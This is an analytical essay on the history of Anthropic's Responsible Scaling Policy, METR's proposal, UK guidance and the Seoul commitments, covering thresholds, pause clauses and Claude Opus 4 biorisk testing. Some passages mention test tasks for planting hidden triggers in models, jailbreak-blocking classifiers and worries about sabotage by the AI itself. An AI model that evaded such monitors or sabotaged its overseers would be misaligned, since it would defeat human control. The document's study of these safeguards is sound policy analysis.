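Anthropic published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023, setting itself the kind of fixed stopping point that the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 lack. It was the first company to publish such a policy, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven others that have since adopted similar ones. Anthropic revised the policy three times, then replaced it with a comprehensive rewrite, version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. Versions 1.0 to 2.2 left a record of nearly two and a half years under an if-then rule.

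### METR's proposal

The idea came from METR, then named ARC Evals, which also advised Anthropic on the text. METR published its own proposal a week after Anthropic's policy. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) says that an RSP specifies how much capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when going further would be too dangerous.

METR listed five components of a good policy. The developer names the test results that would make further scaling unsafe (limits), the safeguards it relies on until those results appear (protections) and a procedure for catching warning signs early (evaluation). It is prepared to pause if its protections fall behind (response). It also lets others verify that it is keeping its commitments, and it does not change the policy in a rushed or opaque way (accountability).

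Karnofsky's 2024 primer repeated two of METR's aims, which were to win support from people who disagree about the danger and to show companies which protections to build first. METR's other aim was practice for regulation. Companies could try tests and safeguards quickly, and governments could later borrow the methods that worked and hire people who had used them. METR expected that voluntary commitments would not be enough on their own. In October 2023 it edited its proposal because some readers worried that the text presented RSPs as a good substitute for regulation.

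METR, and later Karnofsky, asked developers to guard against misuse and theft of any model that could help with biological weapons. Under METR's proposal, a developer that could not prevent misuse would not deploy the model, even internally. If it could not prevent theft, it would protect the weights as well as it could and stop developing models with such capabilities until its security improved. For capabilities that might cause human extinction, a policy might require an indefinite pause.

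METR acknowledged that the scheme needed tests that catch early signs of danger without constant false alarms, and that nobody could be sure of building such tests.

### AI Safety Levels

Anthropic limited its policy to catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage directly caused by a model. It modelled the structure on US biosafety levels, the graded rules for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) set out these AI Safety Levels (ASLs):

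| Level | Dangerous capability | Needed to store the weights | Needed to use the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Obviously none, as in a chess program | Nothing | Nothing |
| ASL-2 | Early signs, such as weapons information too unreliable to be useful | Security against opportunistic attackers, and tests for ASL-3 warning signs | Usage rules, refusal training and misuse detection |
| ASL-3 | A substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse, or low-level autonomy | Security that makes theft by non-state attackers unlikely | Stronger misuse prevention that withstands intensive expert attack |
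| ASL-4 | To be defined before training ASL-3 models | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

The levels had separate requirements for storage and use because a thief could misuse a model that the company had never released. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2.

A model's capability level depended on what it could do after extra training that cost up to 1 per cent as much as the original training. Someone who stole the model could afford that much, and it would probably be enough to remove the model's trained refusals. Refusals therefore counted as a safeguard for the released model but did not lower its capability level.

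The misuse half of the ASL-3 definition had no numerical threshold, because Anthropic was still developing its biology tests with outside experts. For the autonomy half, testers would give the model tasks that a human expert could finish in two to eight hours, such as writing a worm that spreads to undefended computers or adding a hidden trigger to another language model. The model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it reached the threshold if it passed half the tasks. This rule was deliberately cautious, since a model that succeeds on only 7 per cent of tries has about an even chance of passing a given task.

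### Test intervals and the sixfold buffer

Anthropic couldn't test continuously, so a model might cross a threshold between tests. Under version 1.0, Anthropic had to test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better training methods. It also had to test every three months, because fine-tuning and new tools can improve a model after its main training.

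The tests were supposed to trigger early, with a sixfold buffer. Suppose a dangerous capability appears at effective compute D, so that the tests trigger at D/6. In the worst case, a model is just below D/6 at one test and four times larger at the next:

> 4 × D/6 = 2D/3

The model would then trigger the test while still a third short of the dangerous level, so training could continue during testing.

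If a model triggered a test before the next level's security was ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. It could conclude that the test had been too cautious, write a new one and update the policy before resuming. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until that level's security was in place. If the model had already surpassed that level, the company would lock down the weights and senior executives would consider deleting them.

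### The implied pause and the escape clause

Anthropic wrote in version 1.0 that following the scheme "implies that we commit to pause" scaling or delay deployment whenever its safety measures fell behind. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect of the RSP".

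The commitment always had an exception, which in version 1.0 covered an "extreme emergency" where AI could help in the defence, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic might then loosen its restrictions substantially after consulting governments, and would explain its reasons publicly as far as possible.

Version 2.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), made the exception much broader and put it in a footnote. Anthropic might now lower its own required safeguards if another frontier developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Its rationale was that it would then be adding little to the total risk. If it lowered its safeguards, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and invest significantly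 in making the case for regulation to the US government.

That reasoning relies on marginal risk, measured against a baseline that includes competitors' models. Version 1.0 had excluded competitors' language models from the baseline to avoid a "race to the bottom". In version 2.0, Anthropic still measured the weapons threshold against the online resources available in 2023, so a competitor's model could not change the threshold, but it could now lead Anthropic to weaken its response.

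Williams and Freund conclude that all the commitments were conditional in principle, but that Anthropic gave the impression that the pause was binding and did not correct readers who believed this. METR's proposal had also allowed a developer to continue if others rushed ahead, but only after it had exhausted other ways to prevent the risk and had said openly that its own scaling was no longer safe. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal of his work with METR. But readers in 2023 had good reason to think otherwise, since Anthropic had singled out the pause as the policy's most notable feature.

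### The first-year compliance review

Anthropic published a review of its own compliance alongside version 2.0 on 15 October 2024. The company reported four shortfalls and judged that each posed minimal risk.

Anthropic finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It said the extra days had allowed better elicitation, and it extended the interval to six months in the new policy to avoid rushed work. Outsiders can easily check whether a deadline was met, but meeting it is weak evidence that the tests were good. A strict deadline can make the measurement worse if testers stop early to meet it. But a six-month interval lets post-training improvements accumulate for twice as long before anyone has to measure them.

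Testers also replaced the autonomy tasks listed in version 1.0, although the policy could be read as requiring a formal update first. Anthropic believed the new tasks measured the same ability better, and version 1.0 had called the originals placeholders. But the threshold was passing half of the tasks, so choosing harder ones would have raised the capability needed to reach it without any change to the policy's wording.

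Some evaluations omitted basic elicitation techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons in writing before it answers, or best-of-N sampling, in which it makes several attempts and the best one counts. Such omissions make a model look less capable than it is, which biases the decision towards release. Anthropic thought the evaluations were unlikely to have substantially underestimated capabilities, and it began tracking these gaps.

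The fourth shortfall was that the tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Establishing it would require predicting how the model's dangerous abilities would grow with six times as much effective compute, which Anthropic said its techniques could not do with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. The calculation above is valid, but nobody could show that the tests triggered at D/6 rather than at D/2. If they triggered at D/2, a model could pass one test and be at twice the dangerous level by the next.

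Under ISO/IEC 42001, these shortfalls would probably count as nonconformities, which an organisation normally resolves by correcting its conduct. Anthropic did this for elicitation, but it changed the requirements for the deadline and the buffer. Changing the buffer requirement is defensible, since a commitment is of little use if nobody can measure whether it is met. Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexible policies and better tracking of compliance.

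### The burden of proof in version 2.0

Version 2.0 replaced fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was safe enough for its current safeguards. "ASL" now referred only to sets of safeguards, and the thresholds became separate descriptions of capabilities. The new rule was roughly:

> Unless the company can show that C is well below T, act as if C ≥ T and require M.

To show this, Anthropic had to identify the most likely routes to harm and run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. It also had to test versions without safety training, using resources a realistic attacker might have, and forecast how further training and elicitation would change the results. The new rule was stricter because doubt now counted against the model, but vaguer because it set no decisive score and left company executives to decide whether the argument was good enough.

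The weapons threshold, later named CBRN-3 (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain such weapons and use them. Another threshold covered AI that automates AI research. Its upper level was two average years of growth in effective compute within one year, or roughly a thousandfold increase. Anthropic estimated average growth at about 35-fold a year by multiplying gains of 4.2 times from more computing power, 2.8 times from better algorithms and 3 times from post-training improvements. Autonomous replication became a checkpoint that triggered more testing. Cyberattack capabilities had no threshold, only continuing assessment.

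The safeguards were the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, which required protections that could withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and the ASL-3 Security Standard, which required strong protection of the model weights against most attackers. If Anthropic could not meet a standard in time, it could use interim measures that gave the same assurance. If that was also impossible, it would withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until it met the security standard.

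### Management elements in the policy

The policy contained parts of a management system from the start. Under version 1.0, a Responsible Scaling Officer was in charge of implementation and reported quarterly to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on policy changes. The board had to approve any change to the policy. Anthropic also promised to set up a channel for anonymous reports of non-compliance by the time it reached ASL-3.

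Version 2.0 of the policy added protection from retaliation and a route to the board for complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer. An outside reviewer would check compliance with the main procedures about once a year but would not assess whether the company's safety judgements were right. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit similarly leaves risk criteria to the organisation.

The officer had a great deal of power. The same person proposed changes to the policy, interpreted ambiguous passages, approved training and deployment, and received reports of non-compliance. The officer and the chief executive made the capability decisions together. The board and the trust received the decision and the evidence before a release, but the policy did not require their approval.

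### Testing Claude Opus 4

Anthropic had already started work on ASL-3 security when it published version 1.0 of the policy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was still far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold that it didn't need ASL-3 safeguards, but it had improved on some test tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic decided after that release to apply the safeguards to its next most advanced model before knowing whether the policy required them, according to its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

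Testers examined several versions of Claude Opus 4 from different points in training, including some without safety training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) explains that the capability report combined the scores from every version. The company's Frontier Red Team wrote the report, a separate internal team criticised it, and the Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive made the decision.

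The biology tests included knowledge questions, long virology tasks, attempts to evade the screening of DNA orders, and sessions in which experts probed the model for dangerous help. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one test, a controlled trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

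The technical primer *Claude 4* reports that the control group averaged 25 per cent and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63 per cent, each with a margin of 13 points. Scores were 2.53 times as high with the model, against a limit of 2.8. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 raised scores by a factor of 1.70. Because the groups were so small, the ratio for Claude Opus 4 could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3 at the extremes of the two margins, so the trial could not show whether the model was above or below the limit.

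The expert evidence was also mixed. Some outside testers found the model qualitatively different from any they had tried. The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code* quotes Anthropic's finding that testers saw "substantially increased risk" in parts of the process of acquiring a weapon. But the model made critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding.

Anthropic concluded that it could not clearly rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the CBRN-3 threshold, which was enough under its policy to require ASL-3 safeguards. It did rule out the need for ASL-4 safeguards for that model, and for ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Sonnet 4, which it released with ASL-2 safeguards. If the policy had required proof of danger, Anthropic could have released both models with ASL-2 safeguards. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg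 asked how Anthropic had reached its conclusion and whether such tests measure the real danger. A planning exercise tests written plans, but making a weapon also takes laboratory skill.

### The ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic announced the safeguards on 22 May 2025, as Crouse (2025) reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*. The main defence against misuse was a set of classifiers, separate language models that monitor users' messages and Claude's replies and block dangerous exchanges as they happen. Anthropic trained them on synthetic examples of forbidden, borderline and harmless requests. At first they covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also included chemical, radiological and nuclear ones.

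They mainly targeted universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably defeat a model's protections across many questions. Experts had told Anthropic that the greatest risk came from extended help with a long and difficult process, so the company did not aim to block single facts that are easy to find elsewhere. It also searched past conversations for attacks, paid outsiders to report jailbreaks and watched online forums for new ones. It planned to strengthen the classifiers within days or weeks of finding one. Vetted organisations could get exemptions for legitimate research.

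The new safeguards blocked every harmful answer when Anthropic reran its standard harmful requests about biology. Those were simple single requests, however. Testers who attacked the classifiers more persistently found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, for which Anthropic says it identified fixes.

To protect the weights, Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. Employees who needed access had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their permission expired automatically. Company devices blocked unapproved software. Anthropic also began limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Because the files are very large, a low limit gives security staff time to notice a theft. At one megabyte per second, copying one terabyte would take more than eleven days. Security roles made up 5.2 per cent of the workforce,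 near the bottom of the 5 to 10 per cent range that the policy anticipated.

### Commitments changed before the launch

Anthropic changed two relevant commitments in the two months before the launch. In version 2.1, dated 31 March 2025, it dropped the promise to define each safety level's tests before reaching the level below. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) explains in its changelog that capabilities do not fall naturally into discrete levels. The summary on the company's updates page mentioned a new commitment to reconsider all thresholds at each upgrade, but not the dropped promise. The post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* criticised the company for changing its original commitment. By the launch, Anthropic had defined the next weapons threshold and tested Claude Opus 4 against it, but had not yet specified the ASL-4 safeguards.

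The second change came on 14 May, eight days before the launch, when version 2.2 narrowed the ASL-3 Security Standard. In the earlier text, Anthropic had promised controls against most insider risk and excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new text excluded all "sophisticated or state-compromised" insiders. Sophisticated insiders included anyone who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights, so the standard no longer covered theft by the employees best placed to commit it.

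Anthropic argued that the main weapons danger would arise only if many people had an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely than a theft to cause this. It added that too few employees could steal the weights to affect the risk significantly. For automated research, it was more worried about sabotage by the AI itself.

This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fully answer the objection to the timing. Anthropic may have been correcting a mistake, or lowering the requirement to match the security it already had. Anthropic's report on the safeguards warned that stolen weights would give an attacker the persistent, unrestricted access that the weapons scenario depends on. Karnofsky later wrote that people had been confused about whether the standard covered sophisticated employees with authorised access, and that stopping them would have been unrealistic in the time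 available. His account suggests feasibility mattered as well as risk. The two-person approval rule still made theft harder for these insiders, but the policy no longer required Anthropic to show it could stop them.

### After the activation

Anthropic said at the launch that it might remove the ASL-3 safeguards if further study showed that Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, Karnofsky wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high but could not make a good enough case that it was low. He credited the policy with making Claude more resistant to jailbreaks, because the work needed cooperation from many teams with other priorities, but he was unsure whether the result justified the effort. Anthropic kept the safeguards in version 3.0, which no longer included the implied pause.

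## The UK's 2023 guidance and the Seoul commitments

On 27 October 2023, less than six weeks after Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, the UK government offered a similar structure to every leading developer in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. The document described nine processes that a company could adopt. Six repeated promises that many of the developers had made that July, such as testing models and protecting their weights. Two more dealt with misuse and training data. The remaining process, "responsible capability scaling", connected the others through an if-then rule.

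The government called the paper a "potential menu" for a very small number of companies, and following it was voluntary. Officials wanted it to inform discussions at the AI Safety Summit, the first international summit on the subject, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park five days later.

### Seven practices for scaling capability

The government reasoned that because capabilities are "the key driver of risk", safety policies should be proportionate to them, so as not to stifle innovation elsewhere in the industry.

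Responsible capability scaling nevertheless began with risk assessment, the part of a management system in which developers look for risks. The guidance said developers should assess a model before training it as well as before releasing it, because someone could steal a model that the company never meant to release. They should try to cover all plausible and serious risks, including unlikely ones, using model evaluations, experience with earlier models, expert advice and audits of the training data. They should reassess the model if a change, such as access to new tools, could make it more dangerous.

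Under the guidance, developers should then set "risk thresholds" in advance. The government used this term for a mix of harm limits and capability levels. A developer first chooses an outcome to avoid, such as releasing a model that significantly increases the risk of cyberattacks or fraud. It links that outcome to dangerous capabilities, and then to specific test results, so that observers with the same information would agree on whether the model had reached the threshold. It can also set lower buffer thresholds, as Anthropic had done. The government admitted that evaluation methods were too immature to catch every identified risk reliably, so developers should also consider expert forecasts and unexpected findings.

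At each threshold, developers should commit to going ahead only with specified safeguards. They should then assess the residual risk, because safeguards chosen in advance may turn out to be too weak. The government suggested using risk acceptance criteria for this, as other industries do. Its example was the British safety principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which roughly means reducing it until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. In the notation used earlier, the full rule is:

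> If C ≥ T, require M. With M in place, proceed only if R ≤ τ.

The second condition matters when safeguards are imperfect. Suppose a company promises to put filters on any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. It installs them, but testers still extract useful advice in one session out of fifty. A rule that required only the filters would allow the release, whereas under the British version the company also judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The company still chooses τ, as it does under the NIST framework. It should also inform the government when a model reaches a threshold, and again before deployment.

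The next practice was to match safeguards to each stage of a model's use, from further training and internal use to public access, new tools and open release of the weights. The guidance advised developers to start with small or reversible deployments, since nobody can recall weights once they are public. This advice qualifies the government's premise, because a model with the same capabilities can pose very different risks at different stages.

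Developers should also prepare to pause, for example by warning customers that they might lose access to a model and planning how to limit the disruption. Preparing for a pause is weaker than promising one, but a company that has committed to proceed only with certain safeguards has already promised to pause if those safeguards are missing.

The last two practices covered information sharing and internal control. Companies should tell governments and other developers how they assess and reduce risks, including what tests they run and which teams are involved. For internal control, the board might approve the scaling policy, named individuals would be responsible for key decisions, and the company would separate risk management roles so that staff could check one another. The company would also keep records and let outsiders verify that it was following the policy.

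The British template therefore already combined if-then thresholds with a management system. Its practices on thresholds, safeguards and pausing form an if-then rule, while most of the others resemble the requirements of ISO management-system standards.

### From Bletchley to Seoul

Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, asked leading companies in September 2023 to publish their safety policies before the summit. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* named six that did so: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. A companion page to *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) also listed Inflection. Anthropic pointed to its existing policy and said it would like all frontier developers to adopt one. OpenAI set out its approach to increasingly severe risks under the heading "Preparedness Framework".

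Donelan chaired a discussion of scaling policies at Bletchley. According to the chairs' summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), participants disagreed about how far developers should scale up capabilities but agreed on preparing for the risks. They wanted better company policies within "months, not years". They regarded these policies as a baseline and thought governments still needed to set standards and regulate.

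The next summit, in Seoul, turned the menu into promises. On 21 May 2024 sixteen companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories included the main American developers, Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Each promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the following summit, in France. The eight commitments were voluntary:

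| Commitment | What the company promises | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| I | Assess risks throughout a model's life, considering its capabilities, context and safeguards | Risk assessment |
| II | Set and explain thresholds for severe risks, and monitor how close a model is to them | Thresholds |
| III | Explain how safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds | Thresholds |
| IV | Say what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and stop if safeguards cannot reduce the risk enough | Thresholds |
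| V | Keep improving its assessments, thresholds and safeguards, taking account of international standards | Governance |
| VI | Review internal governance and assign roles, responsibilities and resources | Governance |
| VII | Report publicly on how it is carrying out the commitments, with exceptions for sensitive information | Transparency |
| VIII | Explain what part outsiders play, if any, in assessing its risks and its framework | Transparency |

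The thresholds were to mark where severe risks would become "intolerable" without adequate mitigation, a word that the two governments left undefined.

They also allowed more than one kind of threshold. A footnote lets companies define thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards, the setting in which they deploy a model, or other factors, provided that it is possible to assess whether a model has breached them. The stopping rule in commitment IV concerns residual risk:

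> Proceed only if R < τ with safeguards in place. If no safeguards can achieve this, do not develop or deploy.

The Seoul commitment is closer to the stop clause in the NIST framework than to Anthropic's safety levels. The main difference from the NIST clause is that a Seoul signatory has to set the limit in advance, explain how it chose it and give examples of intolerable situations. A company that documents its limit only in an internal file would not meet the commitment.

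The broad definition also suited the policies that companies already had. Holden Karnofsky compared three of them in his primer for the Carnegie Endowment, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). OpenAI rated the risk of its models after applying safeguards. It would deploy a model only if the rating was "medium" or lower, and develop it further only if the rating was "high" or lower. Anthropic attached safeguards to capability levels. Google DeepMind also named capability levels, but would choose the safeguards case by case. If the Seoul text had required companies to fix the safeguards for each capability in advance, Google DeepMind's policy at the time would not have qualified.

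Publicity was the main means of enforcement. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said that the companies would provide "transparency and accountability", according to The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024). But a company can satisfy commitment VIII by explaining that it does not involve outsiders. The signatories may also change their approach as the science develops, if they publish their reasons.

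### What the companies published

More organisations joined by 7 February 2025, shortly before the French summit, according to the UK government's page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reported in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that more than a dozen leading developers had published frameworks by June 2025. All six of the Forum's members at the time (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had one, and each of these six frameworks covered at least two of three dangers: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks, and AI systems that act against human intentions or rapidly improve themselves.

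The Forum found that these frameworks typically used two thresholds in sequence. A capability threshold marked the point at which a model needed closer assessment and stronger protection. A second threshold determined whether the company could deploy the model or train it further once the safeguards were in place. The UK's 2023 guidance used the same sequence, with a test of capability followed by a judgement about residual risk. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) also describes conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards are insufficient, and evaluations designed to bring out a model's full capabilities.

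The companies disagreed about the baseline for measuring risk. Anthropic kept its fixed 2023 baseline for capabilities, whereas Meta counted only "net new" outcomes, meaning those that people could not already achieve with existing tools, including other companies' models. A fixed baseline can put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors are less careful. A moving baseline permits what the Forum calls "risk creep". If a company accepts any model that adds no more than 10 per cent to the existing risk, ten successive models that each add 5 per cent would all pass, but together they would raise the total risk by 63 per cent.

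*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses twelve frameworks that followed Seoul, notes that legislation now uses these voluntary documents as a point of reference.

### Reasons the British government gave

One of the three reasons the government gave for thresholds in its October 2023 paper was that responsible capability scaling would let companies prepare for more dangerous risks before they occurred. This fitted the evidence at the time, since the Bletchley discussion of misuse concluded that models like GPT-4 made attacks only slightly easier for less sophisticated people. A policy of waiting for accidents and learning from them would have had little to learn from, and even one catastrophe could be unacceptable.

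The government did not explicitly mention the lack of loss data, which makes probabilities hard to estimate. The Frontier Model Forum did in 2025, contrasting frontier AI with nuclear engineering, where analysts can often use past rates of component failure. Testers can apply a capability threshold without such rates, but whoever sets the threshold has to guess in advance where the danger begins, with no better data than someone estimating probabilities has.

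The UK government also gave proportionality as a reason. It wanted strict measures for a handful of developers and wrote that responsible capability scaling was not designed for less capable systems. Its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* likewise defined the summit's scope by dangerous capabilities. Thresholds are a convenient way to limit strict measures to a few developers, because they place few demands on companies whose models are far below them. However, the small number of companies is not in itself a reason to prefer thresholds, since seven large developers could have set up full management systems more easily than thousands of small firms could.

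The third reason was that outsiders can check a specific trigger. The government wanted observers with the same information to reach the same answer, and said that this would help with accountability and verification. The Seoul footnote includes a similar requirement. Outside checking is probably the best argument for thresholds, since a named trigger is easier to check than a private risk tolerance if the tests are good enough to show whether it has been reached. Anthropic's novice trial of Claude Opus 4 was inconclusive, however, so observers could have read the same results and disagreed.

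### Reasons that participants gave

METR and Karnofsky said they wanted a promise that both sides of the debate about timing could accept. The government did not give this as a reason, but the Bletchley summary is consistent with it. Participants at Bletchley could not agree on whether to keep scaling, so a conditional plan was a natural thing to agree on.

The breadth of the Seoul list also seems to support the explanation, although most of the companies signed before choosing any thresholds. They agreed that there should be a limit and that each would set its own. That is much easier than agreeing on where the danger begins, so the sixteen signatures are weak evidence that they share a view of the risks. The compromise also favours continued development, because a company may continue developing until its tests give it a reason to stop.

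In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Anthropic's chief executive gave another reason. He said that the computing power behind AI was growing eightfold each year, which made general improvement predictable, but that nobody could predict when a model would acquire a particular skill. He compared this to a car industry in which any new car might suddenly be able to fire a rocket boost. He said developers therefore needed frequent tests and an agreed response, which he described as an "if-then structure".

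AI models can develop skills unpredictably, which is a good reason to test them often, but both management systems and if-then commitments can require frequent tests. An if-then commitment also settles how a company will respond before the results arrive. A company that has just paid for a training run and promised customers a new product has strong reasons to interpret an ambiguous result favourably, more than it had a year earlier.

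### Explanations inferred from timing and personnel

The dates make it plausible that the British government chose thresholds because it was short of time, though nobody in the government said so. In *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), a progress report of 7 September, the chair of the government's new AI research team wrote that the technology department had employed one frontier AI researcher in June. By September the team was growing, but the summit was eight weeks away, so officials had good reason to borrow a structure that somebody else had already worked out.

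The absence of ISO/IEC 42001 is a weaker explanation. ISO and IEC published it in December 2023, so British officials could not have asked companies to get certified to it in October. But they could have modelled voluntary guidance on the current edition of ISO 31000, available since 2018, or the NIST framework, available since January 2023. ISO/IEC 42001 had been out for five months by the Seoul summit, yet the two governments still built their text around thresholds and mentioned international standards only as something for companies to contribute to and take into account.

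There is better evidence that the if-then form reached the government through companies and advisers who already used it. The government partly acknowledged this in its October press release, saying that several companies were already putting responsible capability scaling into action. That was a generous count, since the first such policy, Anthropic's, was less than six weeks old.

The link to advisers is an inference, but a fairly strong one. METR credited the AI researcher Paul Christiano with much of the intellectual content and design of responsible scaling policies. By 7 September, Christiano was on the Taskforce's advisory board and METR was a Taskforce partner. Donelan was discussing responsible scaling in public by 26 September, when METR cited one of her speeches in its proposal. GovAI also wrote memos for British policymakers and lent staff to Donelan's department, according to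 its *Annual Report 2023*. Transformer's *What would evidence-based AI policy* later named the British government among the pioneers of if-then commitments, alongside METR, Christiano and Karnofsky.

None of these documents identifies who drafted the seven practices, though the government said it had consulted academics, companies and civil society. The advisers may have persuaded officials, or officials may have chosen advisers who shared their views. Either way, the idea moved into government strikingly fast. METR wrote in September 2023 that it had designed these policies as a first step for safety-conscious companies rather than "for policymakers". A month later, the government was offering the structure to the whole frontier industry.

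### The G7 code and American guidance

On 30 October 2023, three days after the British paper, the G7 group of large advanced economies published its own voluntary guidance with a different structure, the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (European Commission, 2023). Britain is a member of the G7, whose leaders (2023) jointly welcomed the code.

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* has eleven actions and no capability thresholds. Under the code, developers should identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life, test it at several points and monitor it for misuse after release. They should also adopt and disclose risk management policies, update them regularly and train staff to follow them. They should not build or deploy systems in ways that pose substantial risks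 to safety, security or human rights, but the code provides no test for deciding when a risk is substantial and specifies no safeguards that would make it acceptable.

The G7 code was written under much the same conditions as the British guidance, so none of those shared conditions can be enough to explain why Britain put thresholds first. The code was also for developers of the most advanced systems, and it mentioned biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. The harms were just as hypothetical, and ISO/IEC 42001 was unavailable to both. The G7 had somewhat longer than the British team, having started in May 2023, but it too was writing quickly about a new problem.

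The two documents differed more in the range of harms they covered. The G7 code also dealt with bias, privacy, disinformation and intellectual property. These problems occur with weak models as well as strong ones, so they don't begin at any particular level of capability. Britain had deliberately limited its summit to misuse and loss of control, and its introduction to the event left wider social harms to other processes, including the G7's Hiroshima process. The narrower agenda made thresholds practical, and the advisers supplied a design for them. This explanation is also an inference, but it fits both documents.

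American federal guidance was closer to the G7 code. NIST had already chosen a lifecycle approach in January 2023, and many of the companies Britain was addressing were American. President Biden issued an executive order on AI the day the G7 announced its code, according to VentureBeat's *To promote safe, secure, trustworthy AI, G7 introduces voluntary code of conduct*. The early preference for thresholds was thus limited to one line of policy, from METR and Anthropic through the British government to the summits, and Britain also supported the alternative at the G7.

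According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed at the Seoul summit to develop shared risk thresholds, including for when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks without appropriate safeguards. Their ministers promised to work on proposals over the following months but did not set any thresholds there.

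## Company frameworks measured against risk-management standards

In *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* (2023), Siméon Campos, who had spent about ten months working on AI standards at ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC, compared METR's proposal and Anthropic's first policy with ISO 31000. He published it two days before the British government recommended this kind of policy in its 2023 guidance. Campos argued that a risk manager has to show that a risk is below an acceptable level, whereas under the new policies a company only had to show that a model lacked certain abilities or had certain safeguards, and nobody had worked out how much risk remained.

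### Objections to the first scaling policies

Campos first objected that the thresholds had no probabilities attached. Anthropic had written that an ASL-3 model was "unlikely" to survive on its own in the real world, which could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand. METR had suggested a biological threshold at which most people with a life sciences degree could use the model to match specialists with PhDs. Campos asked whether it would be acceptable if only a tenth of those graduates could. Without a limit on the harm itself, nobody can answer that question, or tell after an accident whether the company managed its risks badly or was unlucky.

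He also objected that the policies had no process for finding dangers the companies had missed. Forecasters and researchers he consulted put the yearly chance of human extinction from an ASL-3 system above 1 per cent, and as high as 5 per cent. The figures come from an informal poll of his acquaintances, which is weak evidence, but Anthropic had published no estimate of its own.

His third objection was to the exception for companies with reckless competitors, which he called the "white knight clause". He wrote that every company considers itself one of the careful ones, so the clause cancels the commitment. Anthropic's version was weak in 2023, but the company broadened it a year later, which supports his objection.

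Campos didn't think the standards were ready to use either. He reported that risk experts from fields such as medical devices considered ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 extremely weak. He wanted developers to start from ISO/IEC 23894 or the Berkeley profile and add the companies' tests and safeguards as detail. Under his proposal, an independent panel would estimate, for example, the yearly chance that a particular state would steal an ASL-3 model. In defense of such estimates, he pointed out that nuclear engineers began calculating accident probabilities in the 1970s, when they also had few accidents to learn from.

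A commenter on Campos's article conceded that the policies were insufficient but said that this was not the real disagreement. The commenter expected that writing scaling policies into law would make stricter rules easier to pass later, because AI's growing economic importance would keep giving legislators new opportunities to act. Campos thought there was too little time for that. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, which defends the policies against more general criticism, argues that even Anthropic's early policy reduced risk by making protective work urgent and a pause more likely. It agrees that voluntary policies cannot replace regulation.

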